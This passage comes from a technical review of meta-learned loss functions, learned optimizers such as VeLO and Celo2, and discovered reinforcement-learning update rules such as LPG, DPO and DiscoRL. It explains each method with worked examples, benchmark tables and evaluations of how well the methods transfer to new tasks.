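| Architecture | Cross-entropy | ML³ | TaylorGLO | EvoMAL |
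|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 52.6 | 77.4 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| VGG-16 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 31.2 |
| AllCNN-C | 28.3 | 28.2 | 41.9 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 24.7 | 60.0 | 24.4 | 23.3 |
| PreResNet | 29.1 | 28.4 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| WideResNet | 22.9 | 24.5 | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 31.8 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 31.7 |

The neural losses from ML³ did worse than cross-entropy on five of the seven architectures, twice by a wide margin. EvoMAL's formulas were safer, but most of their gains were tiny. On AlexNet and VGG-16, every method had beaten cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but lost to it on CIFAR-100. Each search had used a single dataset, so its meta-objective did not favor losses that work on other datasets.

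The length of training also matters. EvoMAL scored its candidates after 500 steps, when its losses were far ahead of those from other searches on AllCNN-C and ResNet-18. After full training they were only marginally ahead. A likely reason is hidden tuning of the learning rate, which can speed up early progress without improving the final model. The loss with its minimum at φ = 6 likewise suited only one run length. Short trials can be enough on an easy task. TaylorGLO found a loss that reached 99.46 percent on MNIST when it judged candidates after 200 steps.

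There is less evidence about whether a supervised loss transfers between architectures. Baikal transferred successfully to CIFAR-10, but the network and the images changed together, and Bechtle and colleagues tested transfer across architectures only in reinforcement learning. TaylorGLO's original gains on CIFAR-10 ranged from zero to three points depending on the architecture, so a good result with one network is weak evidence that a loss will help another.

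## Learned optimizers

With a learned optimizer, people still choose the loss, but the rule for updating the parameters from the loss's gradient is learned. This rule can affect what a model learns, because optimizers that reduce the same loss can produce different models.

### From Adam to a learned update

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v). With common settings, and without a correction that matters mostly early in training, one step is

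m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · ∇L

v ← 0.999 · v + 0.001 · (∇L)²

θ ← θ − α · m/√v

Suppose a parameter has m = 0.10 and v = 0.04, and its new gradient is 0.20. Then m rises to 0.11, v stays at 0.04, and the parameter moves by α · 0.11/0.2, which is 0.00055 if the learning rate α is 0.001. Because the update divides by √v, the parameter would move by the same amount if all its gradients had been a hundred times larger.

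A learned optimizer replaces this formula with a function g, whose meta-parameters η come from an outer loop:

θ ← θ − g(gradient, momentum, training statistics; η)

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022) looked for a version of g that would need little memory and compute in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*. Several later optimizers build on their design, which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) describe in detail in *Celo2*. At each step, the optimizer updates three running averages of the gradient, with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so that it can compare recent gradients with older ones. It also updates an average of the squared gradient for each parameter, and further averages for each row and column of a weight matrix, which take little memory. The optimizer rescales these quantities by their typical size across the matrix. Together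 with the parameter's current value and some numbers that encode the step count, they make 39 inputs per parameter.

A network with two hidden layers of four neurons turns the inputs into a direction d and a magnitude s. The parameter then moves by

Δθ = 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · s)

If d is 0.5 and s is 100, the step is 0.00055, the same as Adam's. The small constants keep meta-training stable, since s would have to reach about 693 to double the step. The optimizer applies the same 197-meta-parameter network to every parameter, so it can run on a model of any size, although it may not work well at every size.

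### From the first learned optimizers to VeLO

Researchers were meta-learning simple update rules for small networks in the early 1990s. In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues credit Andrychowicz and colleagues with reviving the idea for deep learning in 2016. The 2016 optimizer was an LSTM, a network with a memory that carries over from step to step, and was trained by backpropagating through the inner training run. In 2017, Wichrowska and colleagues added a second level that processes whole groups of parameters, and they meta-trained their optimizer on a large set of synthetic tasks. Work in 2020 moved to more realistic tasks.

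VeLO (versatile learned optimizer) took this approach much further. The network that updates individual parameters runs millions of times per step, so it has to be tiny, but a tiny network can't work well on many kinds of task. VeLO therefore adds a 512-unit LSTM that runs only once per tensor (a weight matrix or similar array) at each step. The LSTM generates the tiny network's weights from summary statistics of the gradients, the recent trend in training loss and the fraction of the run completed, so the update rule can vary between parts of the model and change during training.

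The meta-training tasks included classifying images, generating images, modelling language and training other learned optimizers. A program varied the architecture, depth, width, dataset and loss at random. It also altered training, for example by delaying gradients or lowering numerical precision.

VeLO's meta-objective was the training loss at the end of the run. Metz and colleagues found that this led to lower final losses than the more common choice, the average loss over the run, but it also means VeLO can let the loss stall or even rise partway through. They estimated the meta-gradient with evolution strategies on complete training runs to avoid a bias toward early results. Meta-training used about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips), roughly ten times the compute used to train the language model GPT-3, according to Moudgil and colleagues.

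Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. They measured its speed by how many steps Adam, tuned over 15 learning rates, needed to reach the same training loss. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times faster on about half of them and more than sixteen times faster on 14 percent. A single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on over 85 percent of tasks.

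These speedups are measured in training steps rather than time. VeLO needs about 50 times as much computation per parameter as simple hand-designed optimizers. This may still be a small part of the total, because computing the gradients usually takes much longer. Metz and colleagues estimated an overhead of about 2 percent for a language model with 540 billion parameters, but in practice they saw overheads ranging from minimal to 100 percent.

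The learned optimizer VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs that approached or exceeded 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer. A simulated four-legged robot trained using PPO with VeLO learned to walk, but it earned much less reward than with Adam.

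VeLO needs no learning rate, but the user has to supply the total number of training steps in advance. VeLO uses this number to schedule its updates, and the loss typically drops sharply just before the end of the run. This makes it difficult to continue training past the planned end. A test on 620 tasks compared methods of continuing. Letting the step count run past the stated total gave the worst result in 52 percent of cases, and raising the stated total usually worked better.

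### The independent evaluation

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons: classifying photographs, reconstructing medical scans, predicting properties of molecules and predicting clicks on advertisements. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, without tuning them for each task.

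The benchmark sets a target for each task and measures how quickly an optimizer reaches it. An optimizer scores 1 if it is always the fastest and 0 if it never gets close to the fastest. The test included a second version of VeLO that received 75 percent of the estimated number of steps as its input.

| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
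|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, 75 percent input | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The other two baselines, both gradient descent with momentum, scored zero throughout. The results did not support the claim of faster training. Adam reached the training target on all four tasks within the time limit, while VeLO reached it on one. VeLO did better on validation data, reaching three of the four targets in time, while Adam reached one.

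After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task and the lowest validation loss only on the photographs. The molecule result reverses an earlier one from Metz and colleagues, who tested VeLO on six MLCommons tasks and found that it matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on all except the same molecule task. A comparison on a few tasks can evidently depend a lot on how researchers set up the baseline.

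The claim that VeLO needs no tuning was only partly right. When given the full step count as input, VeLO reached the training target on the molecule task but not on the advertising task. When given 75 percent of that count, it reached the target on the advertising task but not on the molecule task. Getting the best result would therefore require trying several step counts, much as with a learning rate.

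Rezk and colleagues also concluded that VeLO transfers poorly to new tasks, although they chose tasks close to those in its meta-training, which included similar architectures and smaller versions of the same photographs. Different Adam baselines may explain part of the gap between the two evaluations. On the 83 small tasks, basic Adam had a tuned learning rate, whereas Rezk and colleagues gave Adam a schedule that raises the learning rate and then lowers it. VeLO had learned a similar schedule, which may account for some of its advantage over basic Adam. The schedule can't explain VeLO's wins over NAdamW, whose 1,000 settings included such schedules. The evidence is consistent with VeLO being a strong optimizer on small tasks but losing its lead on larger ones.

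### One loss, several solutions

On the photographs, VeLO ended with more than twice Adam's training loss (0.105 against 0.047) but a lower validation loss (1.50 against 1.94). Why did VeLO produce a better model despite reducing the training loss less?

A model with many parameters can often fit its training data in many ways. Take a loss with two parameters,

L(a, b) = ½(a + b − 2)²

The loss is zero wherever a + b = 2. Its slope is the same for both parameters, so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves them equally and stops at (1, 1). An optimizer that takes steps three times as large for a would stop at (1.5, 0.5). Both solutions have zero loss, but their predictions can differ on new data where the output depends on a and b in another way.

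Rezk and colleagues give a simpler reason for the result on photographs. The networks were overfitting, so an optimizer that fits the training data less closely can do better on new images. This is probably part of the explanation, but how closely a model fits the training data doesn't fully determine how well it does on new data. Gradient descent with heavy-ball momentum, one of the baselines, fitted the training images even less closely than VeLO, with a training loss of 0.258, and its validation loss was 1.69. VeLO's advantage here was also small compared with what tuning can do. It reached 72.9 percent validation accuracy, while a tuned configuration reached 77.4 percent.

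An outer loop can score models on held-out data, as some searches for learned losses do. The meta-objective can then affect what a model learns without any change to its loss. A learned update rule g can also produce updates that don't reduce the loss, because its form doesn't require them to follow the gradient downhill. VeLO's meta-objective was the final training loss, so its outer and inner loops optimized for much the same thing.

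### Lion, an optimizer found as a program

VeLO's rule consists of network weights, whereas Lion, which Chen, Liang and colleagues published in 2023 in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, fits in three lines:

c = 0.9 · m + 0.1 · ∇L

θ ← θ − α · (sign(c) + λθ)

m ← 0.99 · m + 0.01 · ∇L

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The λθ term (weight decay) pulls every parameter slightly toward zero. Apart from that term, all parameters move by exactly α at each step. In the Adam example, with m = 0.10 and a new gradient of 0.20, c is 0.11 and the parameter moves by the full 0.001, nearly twice as far as with Adam. A new gradient of −0.20 would give c = 0.07 and the same step, but a gradient of −1 would make c negative and reverse the step. Lion stores one running average per parameter instead of Adam's two.

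An evolutionary search over short programs found the rule, scoring each program by how well it trained small models. The researchers then removed redundant parts of the resulting program, which helped turn it into a readable formula.

Lion has not displaced Adam. In 2026, Moudgil and colleagues still described Adam as the optimizer that large-scale training often relies on. Their main hand-designed baselines were AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and the newer optimizer Muon, so their results don't show how Lion compares with recent learned optimizers.

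### Cheaper meta-training and a stronger rival

After VeLO, researchers tried to get similar results with far less compute. μLO, from 2024, used an existing method, μP, which adjusts a network's starting weights and step sizes to its width so that settings found on a small model also suit a wider one. Celo, which Moudgil and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours but did not work well on large tasks. They attribute this to its learned step-size schedule, which did not carry over to those tasks.

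Their next optimizer, Celo2, requires the user to set the step size. Meta-training learns only the pattern of changes within each tensor, which the optimizer then rescales to a standard size. Users lose the ability to train without a learning rate, which VeLO promised, but in exchange meta-training took only 4.5 GPU-hours, on networks with one hidden layer that classified 8-by-8-pixel images.

Celo2 nevertheless trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than those networks, and outperformed both AdamW and VeLO. In a 50,000-step run on photographs, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It roughly matched AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO stagnated at a much lower score.

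This transfer depended on randomly rescaling the parameters during meta-training, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Without the rescaling, the validation loss of a small language model rose from 3.81 to 4.42. Celo2's success also comes partly from hand-designed parts. It uses Adam for certain parameters, such as those that represent individual words. It also borrows a step from Muon called orthogonalization, which makes an update to a weight matrix about equally strong in all directions, including rare ones that would otherwise contribute little. A fully learned version without these additions was stable on a model with 124 million parameters, but each addition improved its results.

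Muon is the most informative comparison for Celo2 because it applies the same orthogonalization to plain momentum. Moudgil and colleagues compared the two on the 124-million-parameter model. With the same scaling factor as Muon, Celo2 ended with a loss of 3.3559, against 3.3564 for Muon, a difference too small to show that the learned part is better than ordinary momentum. With its default scaling, Celo2 reached only 3.3679. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, and orthogonalization made it about 1.3 times slower.

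*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) changes the meta-training method instead of the optimizer. Most methods start every inner run from random weights, so they spend much of their compute on the early steps, which are easy to learn. The new method, ELO, saves the state at which a run had its lowest loss and often starts the next run from there. Because this made meta-training unstable, ELO first trains the optimizer to copy the updates of a hand-designed one, then gradually replaces this goal with the task's own loss so that the learned optimizer can improve on the one it copied.

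The resulting version of Celo2 took under seven GPU-hours to meta-train. It beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. The two wins are weaker evidence than they look, because Huang and colleagues used the 30-million-parameter model to choose which optimizer to copy and the 124-million-parameter model to choose how often to resume from a saved state.

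On photographs, the ELO version of Celo2 reached 76.1 percent accuracy with one architecture, compared with 75.8 percent for AdamW, and 76.4 percent with another, compared with 74.0 percent. The learned optimizers overfitted at the level of data augmentation (random alteration of the training images) that suited AdamW. They needed stronger augmentation, which made AdamW perform worse. Replacing the optimizer can therefore mean retuning other parts of training.

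Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They meta-trained on only four tiny image tasks, and they expect larger-scale meta-training and μP to help. So far, learned optimizers have come to take little compute to produce and can beat AdamW on several realistic tasks, but they have not been shown to outperform Muon on the largest language model in these tests.

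## Reinforcement-learning update rules discovered from experience

Because a reinforcement-learning agent has no correct answers to learn from, its update rule must construct targets from the rewards. The rule determines what the agent predicts about the future, how experience turns into targets for those predictions, and how the predictions change the policy. Under most hand-designed rules, the agent predicts value, bootstraps from the next state, and favors actions with a positive advantage. Early discovery methods learned only the policy loss, while later ones also used the outer loop to learn what the agent should predict.

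### Learned losses for the policy

Rein Houthooft and colleagues used evolution strategies to find such a loss in *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018). Their loss is a small network that takes in the agent's recent observations and actions along with its current policy. The outer loop scores each candidate loss by using it to train a simulated robot from scratch and measuring the final return. The loss does not receive the reward as an input in tasks where the reward can be inferred from the agent's observations. In those tasks, the reward influences the agent only through the outer loop's selection of the loss.

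A random loss gives an agent nothing useful to learn from, so Houthooft and colleagues began with a hand-designed loss, such as PPO's, and faded it out during meta-training. Robots learned faster with the learned loss than with an ordinary policy-gradient method, and the loss also worked on a task outside the range used to find it. However, Lu, Kuba and colleagues point out in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) that its results vary much more than PPO's, and they don't expect it to do well in environments whose dynamics differ greatly from those of the meta-training tasks.

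Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, used meta-gradients instead of evolution. In their method, MetaGenRL, each agent has a critic, a network that estimates Q and learns from the usual hand-written bootstrapped target. The policy's parameters θ follow the learned loss L:

θ′ = θ − ∇L(θ, η)

The outer loop then adjusts η to increase Q(s, π′(s)), the critic's estimate of the return when the updated policy π′ chooses the action. It can therefore improve the loss after a single policy update, whereas evolution can do so only after a full training run. However, because the score is an estimate, a loss can score well by leading the policy toward actions whose returns the critic overestimates.

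In MetaGenRL, a population of agents in different environments shares a learned loss with about 15,000 meta-parameters, compared with 384,000 parameters in each agent's policy and critic. Kirsch and colleagues argue that separating the loss from the policy makes it harder to memorize the meta-training tasks, because the outer loop can change a policy only through the loss. The loss successfully trained new agents in quite different environments and sometimes beat hand-designed algorithms. Lu and colleagues, however, conclude that MetaGenRL does not improve on DDPG, the hand-designed algorithm it builds on. MetaGenRL also still depends on a human-defined value function.

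### Learned Policy Gradient

In 2020, Oh and colleagues removed the value function too. Their Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) trains agents that output a policy π and a list y of 30 non-negative numbers that sum to 1. These numbers have no preassigned meaning, so the outer loop has to find both something useful for the agent to predict and a way to use the predictions.

The rule is an LSTM that works backward through a stretch of the agent's experience. At each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor γ, the probability of the chosen action, and the predictions y for the current and next situations. It returns a number π̂ and a target list ŷ. The agent's parameters then change in the direction

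Δθ ∝ π̂ · ∇log π(a|s) − c · ∇KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)

The first term raises the probability of the chosen action a if π̂ is positive and lowers it if π̂ is negative. The second term moves the predictions toward their target, and c sets its strength. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If π̂ were the advantage and y represented value, this would be an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy and a value function together.

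Working backward makes it easier to give earlier actions credit for later rewards. If three steps have rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a hand-written rule that starts at the last step calculates a return of 1 for that step, then 0.9 and 0.81 for the two before it. LPG processes experience in the same order, but its learned weights determine what information is carried back.

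This is not enough when a reward is far away. The agents updated their parameters every 20 steps, while most episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps. A reward 500 steps ahead can affect the current update only if the predictions at the end of the 20 steps already contain information about it. The outer loop therefore had to discover a form of bootstrapping. This is a difficult search because the predictions have no effect on behavior until the rule uses them, and using them doesn't help until they contain something useful. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), a paper on choosing environments for discovering such rules, Jackson and colleagues call the function that produces the predictions a bootstrap function. They mention how often an agent visits each situation as an example of what the predictions could encode besides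 value.

LPG's restricted inputs also help it transfer. It receives the probability of the chosen action, but not the action itself or the agent's observations. The same rule can therefore train agents that observe a grid or a video-game screen, with any number of actions.

The meta-objective was the agent's return at the end of its training. To save memory, Oh and colleagues calculated the meta-gradient over a shorter sliding window of updates. They also added four terms to the return. Two reward variety in the policy and in the predictions, and two penalize large values of the targets, π̂ and ŷ. Meta-training tended to be very unstable if they removed the regularization of either the predictions or the size of the targets. The outer loop therefore included some human assumptions about what a good rule looks like.

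Different environments also need different learning rates, which can give the outer loop contradictory signals about how large π̂ should be. During meta-training, a simple trial-and-error algorithm chose the learning rate and c for each environment. On new environments, people had to set both by hand, as with an ordinary algorithm.

The meta-training tasks were fifteen small environments. In ten of them, agents moved around a grid and collected objects worth 1 or −1, with the objects in fixed or random places. In the other five, the first action determined whether the agent received 1 or −1 at the end of the episode, so the agent had to connect that reward with a much earlier decision.

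On most of these environments, LPG outperformed A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The outer loop improved LPG using a simple, hand-designed policy gradient method closely related to A2C. Oh and colleagues also tested a version that learned only the policy update and kept an ordinary value function. This version performed much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C, which suggests that most of the gain came from learning what to predict.

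The outer loop had led the agents to predict something close to a value function, with several time horizons at once. In a grid world, some of the 30 predicted numbers were large near objects with positive rewards and spread to nearby positions, much as true values do. Oh and colleagues then trained a small network to calculate true values from the predictions. For the agents' own discount factor, 0.995, this worked almost as well as starting from an ordinary value estimate. The network also recovered the values for discount factors down to 0.9, which put more weight on rewards in the near future. A single value estimate doesn't contain enough information for this.

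Ordinary value estimates provably converge in small environments where the agent can store a separate value for every situation. LPG has no such guarantee, and its predictions could in principle cycle or grow without limit. In tests on 128 grid worlds, its predictions converged to nearly the same values from different random starting points. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only environments similar to those in meta-training.

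Most surprisingly, agents trained with LPG performed better than humans on 14 Atari games, even though Atari games are far more complex than anything in LPG's meta-training. LPG did worse than A2C overall, though it beat A2C on a few games. It learned slowly on *Breakout* and settled too early on a poor policy in *Yars' Revenge*. Oh and colleagues warn that a discovered rule may pick up unintended biases from its training environments.

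People still chose LPG's inputs, the number of predictions and the form of the update. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* instead searches over program code.

### Discovered Policy Optimisation

Lu and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the search space much smaller. They kept PPO's value function and advantages and learned only a drift function, which penalizes changes to the policy. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage. The agent tries to maximize the average of

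r · A − D(r, A)

where D is the drift. An existing theory, Mirror Learning, gives two conditions on D. It must never be negative and must be zero when the policy stays the same, and its slope must also be zero there. Any drift that meets these conditions gives an algorithm whose policy never gets worse from one update to the next and converges to an optimal one. PPO belongs to this family.

The learned drift is a small network designed to meet the conditions. Its eight inputs, such as (1 − r)A and log r, are all zero when r is 1, and the network has no constant terms, so its output is zero there too. The last step subtracts a tiny number and replaces negative results with zero, which keeps the drift non-negative and makes it flat around r = 1. The guarantee therefore holds for any meta-parameters the outer loop finds.

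The guarantee applies to an agent that exactly maximizes the objective at every update, but real agents estimate the objective from samples and take a few gradient steps. Membership in the family also does not ensure good results in practice. When Lu and colleagues learned a drift from scratch on five simulated robot tasks, it reproduced part of PPO's limit on policy changes but performed much worse than a drift that started close to PPO's.

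They meta-trained the better version, Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), with evolution strategies on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant. Its score was the final return. LPO then outperformed PPO on most of eight robot tasks, even though the training settings had been chosen for PPO. Lu and colleagues plotted the learned function, identified two main features and wrote a formula that reproduces them. They called the resulting algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). Its drift is

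D = max(0, u − 2 · tanh(u/2)), with u = (r − 1) · A, if A is positive or zero

D = max(0, u − 0.6 · tanh(u/0.6)), with u = A · log r, if A is negative

The derivative of the objective with respect to r gives the strength of the push on an action's probability, upward if positive and downward if negative. The PPO column uses a 20 percent band.

| Advantage | New probability relative to old | Push under PPO | Push under DPO |
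|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

PPO stops raising a good action's probability at the edge of the band, while DPO keeps favoring the action beyond it, but less and less strongly. DPO's push starts to weaken sooner for very large advantages, which may be errors in the value estimates. For an action with an advantage of −1, DPO lowers the probability to about 56 percent of its old value and raises it again if it falls further. Agents therefore keep trying actions that currently look poor. On Ant, their policies stayed more varied than PPO's throughout training. Some hand-designed algorithms achieve this effect by adding a bonus for variety to the objective.

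DPO matched LPO's performance, so the two features account for most of what the outer loop had found. LPO's drift also had sharp spikes near r = 1, but adding them to the formula did not help, and Lu and colleagues suspect that they are mostly artifacts of the network. The main caveat is that LPO may have adapted to details of the underlying PPO program, which favored short running time over efficient use of experience.

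### DiscoRL

DiscoRL returned to LPG's more ambitious approach at a much larger scale. Oh and colleagues describe the discovery process, and Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, gives further details of the released rule. The process has five steps:

1. Each agent produces a policy, an estimate of value and further predictions with no assigned meaning. These include a list of 600 numbers and predictions that depend on which action the agent takes.
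2. A meta-network takes in the agent's outputs and rewards and sets targets for the policy and the predictions without assigned meanings. One recurrent part of it, with 256 units, processes a stretch of experience. Another, with 128 units, keeps a memory from one update to the next over the agent's whole training run.
3. The agent changes its parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets. At first the meta-network's weights are random, so the targets are useless.
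4. Many agents learn in this way at the same time, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates how well they perform and uses the meta-gradient to adjust the meta-network's weights.
5. When discovery ends, the weights are frozen. The rule can then train new agents in unseen environments. The memory still changes during each agent's training, but the way it changes is fixed.

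DiscoRL keeps an ordinary value estimate, whereas LPG's predictions had to serve as a value function. Luo describes the estimate's target as coming from Retrace, a hand-designed method that bootstraps from older experience. The outer loop did not have to rediscover value, and DiscoRL's other predictions could represent something else. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions identify important upcoming events on moderate time scales, such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's policy will be.

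The two main versions, Disco57 and Disco103, differ in the environments used to discover them. ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 has thirty tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

| Rule | Discovered on | Unseen test domains |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
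| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than those used for discovery. The rule improved as they increased the number and variety of environments and the total amount of experience. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPUv3 cores, according to Luo, or about 123,000 core-hours. Google DeepMind published the rule's weights, so others can use it without repeating the discovery process.

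### What Disco103's memory does

Disco103's weights are public, but reading them doesn't reveal what the rule does with its memory, whereas a person can work out from DPO's formula what it does to a given action. In September 2026, Luo investigated Disco103's memory by interfering with it while agents learned. In separate interventions, Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, froze it partway through training, and replaced it with the memory from a different run. The agents' own parameters continued to change in each case.

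Most of the tests used small games such as Catch, in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. In one experiment, Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the numbers that enter the update. With normal memory, agents closed at least 80 percent of the gap between random and perfect play at every scale. With the memory reset to zero, they did so only at scales from 1 to 1,000.

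DQN relies on a hand-designed fix for differences in reward size, whereas Disco103 handles at least part of the problem through its memory, without anyone having programmed it to do so. The experiment covered only six orders of magnitude, so the range of reward sizes Disco103 can handle may be wider. The lower end of the range is less certain, because agents with normal memory averaged 0.68 at the smallest scale in a separate set of 12 runs on different hardware, below the threshold of 0.8.

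The benefit of memory also depends on the task. In a longer version of Catch, memory widened the range only from two orders of magnitude to three. In a simplified *Breakout*, agents with and without memory both kept most of their performance at all five scales Luo tested.

Replacing the memory showed that old information can also do harm. Luo gave new agents with rewards at the 0.001 scale a memory from a run at the 1,000 scale. The agents scored 0.53 if the memory could change afterward, but 0.02 if Luo restored the old memory after every update. With a fixed memory from a run at their own scale, they scored 0.93. For agents at the 1,000 scale, a mismatched memory made almost no difference.

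### An advantage that came from stored data

Luo tested whether a rule with memory is well suited to changing environments by comparing Disco103 with DQN on Catch. One version of the test reversed the controls after 87,000 steps, halfway through training, and another moved the reward instead. At first, Disco103 seemed to adapt far better than DQN.

Both systems train on past experience from a replay buffer, which discards the oldest experience when full. DQN's buffer held 100,000 steps, so when the game changed it still contained everything from the old version. This outdated experience made up more than half of the buffer for the next 50,000 steps. Luo repeated the test with DQN's buffer reduced to 28,672 steps, the same as Disco103's, and with a buffer that was emptied when the game changed. The numbers below are Disco103's average score after the change minus DQN's.

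| DQN's replay buffer | Controls reversed | Reward moved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | +0.516 | +0.484 |
| 28,672 steps, as for Disco103 | −0.090 | +0.070 |
| Emptied at the change | −0.315 | −0.090 |

DQN's update rule was the same in every row. Disco103's large initial advantage came mostly from discarding old experience sooner. With equal buffers, DQN adapted slightly better to reversed controls, and Disco103 adapted slightly better to a moved reward. The last row is somewhat unfair to Disco103, because emptying the buffer at the right moment requires knowing when the game has changed.

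Another test also gives little evidence that the memory is responsible for adaptation. When Luo reversed the agent's observations, agents with a frozen memory ended with a score of 1.00, compared with 0.99 for those with a normal one. The agents with a frozen memory could still learn because their own parameters continued to change.

A discovered update rule can be useful in ways that nobody planned, but researchers can't tell from a good result alone which part of the system produced it. They know what each part of a hand-designed algorithm is for, although they can be wrong about whether it works, whereas they have to form hypotheses about the parts of a discovered rule and test them by experiment. Even then, it is easy to mistake the effects of the replay buffer and other components that people chose for properties of the rule.

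The audit's findings about memory come from much simpler games than those behind Disco103's main results. Luo also tried the full Atari version of *Pong*, but none of the 30 agents improved by even two points. This failure probably reflects the training setup more than the rule, because Disco103 was discovered on environments of this kind and the first layer of the agents' network had stopped responding to the test images. On DeepSea, a test of exploration with a rare reward, Disco103 solved environments up to the same depth as A2C and DQN.

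### Learning alongside other agents

Disco103 was discovered using agents that each trained in their own environment, so it never had to deal with a partner that was also learning. Luo and Li (2026) tested this case in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* and compared the rule with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. In a short navigation task, a Disco103 agent and its partner improved their joint return by 1.07. But the partner's learning hid a slight decline in the agent's own contribution, because the trained agent's return with the partner's original, untrained policy was 0.12 lower than before training.

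The results were better in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, which they often collided with. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration to rule out some other explanations, but the systems also differ in their networks and replay buffers, so the update rule may not explain the whole difference.

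Disco103's meta-objective measured how well agents performed in their own environments. It did not separately score working with new partners, recovering from a change or coping with unusual reward sizes, so the rule has these abilities only to the extent that they improved that performance. Luo proposes that future searches score some of them directly. The outer loop would then optimize for more of what people want from a learning rule, but people would still have to choose which abilities to measure.

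## Choosing the environments in which a rule is discovered

The choice of meta-training tasks also limits which abilities an outer loop can select for. If no task has a long delay between an action and its reward, handling such delays well doesn't improve a rule's score. Oh and colleagues found that meta-training on environments with such delays significantly improved the Atari results of Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), and that these results also improved quickly as the number of environments grew.

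The order of the tasks can matter too. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) searched over programs and first tested whether each candidate could train an agent to balance a pole on a cart. Only candidates that passed went on to harder environments, so the search rejected any algorithm that failed at pole balancing, even if it might have done well elsewhere.

LPG's training sets differed in both the number and the kind of environments. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* separated the two effects. Jackson and colleagues meta-trained LPG on random sets of grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar, a group of simplified Atari games. Larger sets led to better results, but five hand-designed grid worlds worked better than 64 random ones and, on one MinAtar game, better than 1,024. The theoretical analysis in *An Information-Theoretic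 Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also suggests that adding tasks may not help unless enough of them are relevant to the target environment.

### Unsupervised environment design

Designing environments by hand takes time and requires knowing in advance which environments will be useful. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed automating this work. In unsupervised environment design, developers supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm sets them while the agent trains. Each setting of the parameters is called a level.

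The simplest algorithm sets the parameters at random, but randomly placed blocks rarely form a maze. An adversary that chooses levels to minimize the agent's return has the opposite problem, since it can simply put the goal where no agent can reach it. Dennis and colleagues used regret instead:

regret = best achievable return on the level − the agent's return

On an impossible level both returns are equally low, so the regret is zero. The agent should then follow a minimax-regret policy, one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues proved that, in tasks where success and failure are clearly distinct, such a policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some policy can do so.

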